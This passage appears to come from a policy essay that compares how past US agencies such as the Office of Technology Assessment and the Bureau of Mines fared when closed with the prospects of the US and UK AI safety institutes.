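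Closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) saved little money. The American Institute of Physics reported at the time that OTA had about 150 staff and cost $22 million a year, less than 1% of the $2.4 billion legislative budget, from which Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million (AIP 1995). Critics said that OTA's reports took too long, that some were biased, and that other organizations could do the work. According to OTA's closing report, members of both parties on its governing board fought for it up to the final House-Senate negotiations. Few other members seem to have needed its work enough to give up savings for it.

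Other organizations took over some of OTA's work, but slowly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, began producing technology assessments in 2002 and had completed 16 by the end of 2019, an average of less than one a year. OTA released around 50 reports a year at its height, according to AIP's *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*. That count includes shorter papers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.

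In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a larger science and technology office with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140, roughly matching the old staff of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress closed in 1995. The same year, the House voted $6 million to revive OTA, but the final budget left the money out. By then, GAO's new capacity had become an argument against a revival, because OTA would have duplicated it.

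### The Bureau of Mines, 1996

The same Republican majority targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. Lewis recounts that it eliminated the Bureau of Mines, merged most of the National Biological Service into the Geological Survey, and kept the Survey. The Bureau of Mines had researched mine safety, minerals, materials and pollution.

Murphy (1997), in *Update on the continuing functions of the former US Bureau of Mines*, reports that about 1,200 employees lost their jobs in March 1996 and about 600 moved to other agencies. The US Department of the Interior put the dismissals at about 1,000 and said that almost $100 million of programmes, 66% of the total, ceased. Six research centres closed, along with the division that analysed minerals policy. The Geological Survey took over some of the work on mineral statistics.

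The health and safety research in Pittsburgh and Spokane survived. It moved first to the Energy Department and then permanently to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which already studied other dangers at work. According to a NIOSH reorganization document, 413 posts were transferred on 11 October 1996, and everyone in the programme would continue working in one of the new divisions.

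This research had several advantages. Mine safety law required the government to study such hazards, whichever agency employed the researchers. Another institute's mission fitted the work, and whole laboratories could transfer without their staff having to move to another city. The sources don't show which of these advantages mattered most. No similar law required the policy analysts' work, and there was no obvious institution to take it over.

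### What helped, and whether the AI institutes have it

Four factors recur in these cases.

| Factor | Clearest earlier case | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The EPA kept programmes that laws required and lost its noise programme | None of its own | None |
| People who need the output | Scientists defended the Bureau of Standards | Support from senators and OpenAI, but publication stopped in June 2026 | Ministers use its advice, and outsiders can read its findings |
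| Staff and functions that can move | Mine safety research went to NIOSH | Other parts of NIST or security agencies could take the work | Moved whole to the prime minister's office |
| Visible failure | Waste sites discredited the EPA cuts | The 2026 breaches brought attention but no larger budget so far | £120 million announced after the breaches |

A statute protects an agency most when it assigns the agency a duty. OTA's statute defined the office's purpose, but when the funding stopped, nobody could point to a missed legal deadline. Requiring CAISI to certify auditors, as the June 2026 House draft proposed, may therefore protect the center better than a clause that merely establishes it.

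To survive, an agency needs users who depend on its work so much that closing it would cause serious problems. Industry relied on the Bureau of Standards to calibrate its instruments, and when the bureau tried to hand over even the routine calibrations to commercial laboratories, they found the work unattractive. OTA's readers could get similar, if shorter, briefings elsewhere. CAISI and UK AISI are probably harder to replace than OTA but easier to replace than the bureau, because companies can hire other testers, but those testers cannot easily match the two institutes' classified knowledge.

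Moving an agency's staff and functions elsewhere can preserve its work even if the agency closes. It also makes closure easier to defend, since officials can say that the important parts will continue. If either institute closed suddenly, its software and methods might pass to another public body, but many of its best engineers might join the AI developers whose models they used to test, which would gladly hire them.

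A visible failure restores an agency only if people connect the failure with the work that stopped. Leaking waste sites were plainly the EPA's responsibility, but a poorly informed law looks much like any other bad law, so it was hard to blame one on OTA's absence. Neither AI institute had a duty to supervise the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Governments can also meet the new demand for oversight by creating other bodies, as the US and UK both did in October 2026.

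### Limits of the comparison

Four cases cannot show how much any factor contributes, particularly when they are well known because of how they ended. The Bureau of Standards case is famous partly because Astin got his job back. The same Eisenhower administration abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and moved its functions to two other agencies. That bureau had upset members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices. Lewis adds that a powerful farm organization opposed it and that one of its surveys in Mississippi had angered Southern conservatives. Its abolition gives less reason to expect that good technical work will find defenders.

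The four bodies were also American, and Congress helped determine what happened to each. A British prime minister with a majority can reorganize a department with much less resistance, so UK AISI has no close equivalent to the protection that divided government gives American agencies.

Most of these agencies were older and far larger than the AI institutes. The Bureau of Standards was half a century old when Weeks tried to remove its director, and the EPA had thousands of employees. OTA, with about 150 people, was the closest in size to UK AISI, but it had more than two decades to win supporters before Congress stopped funding it.
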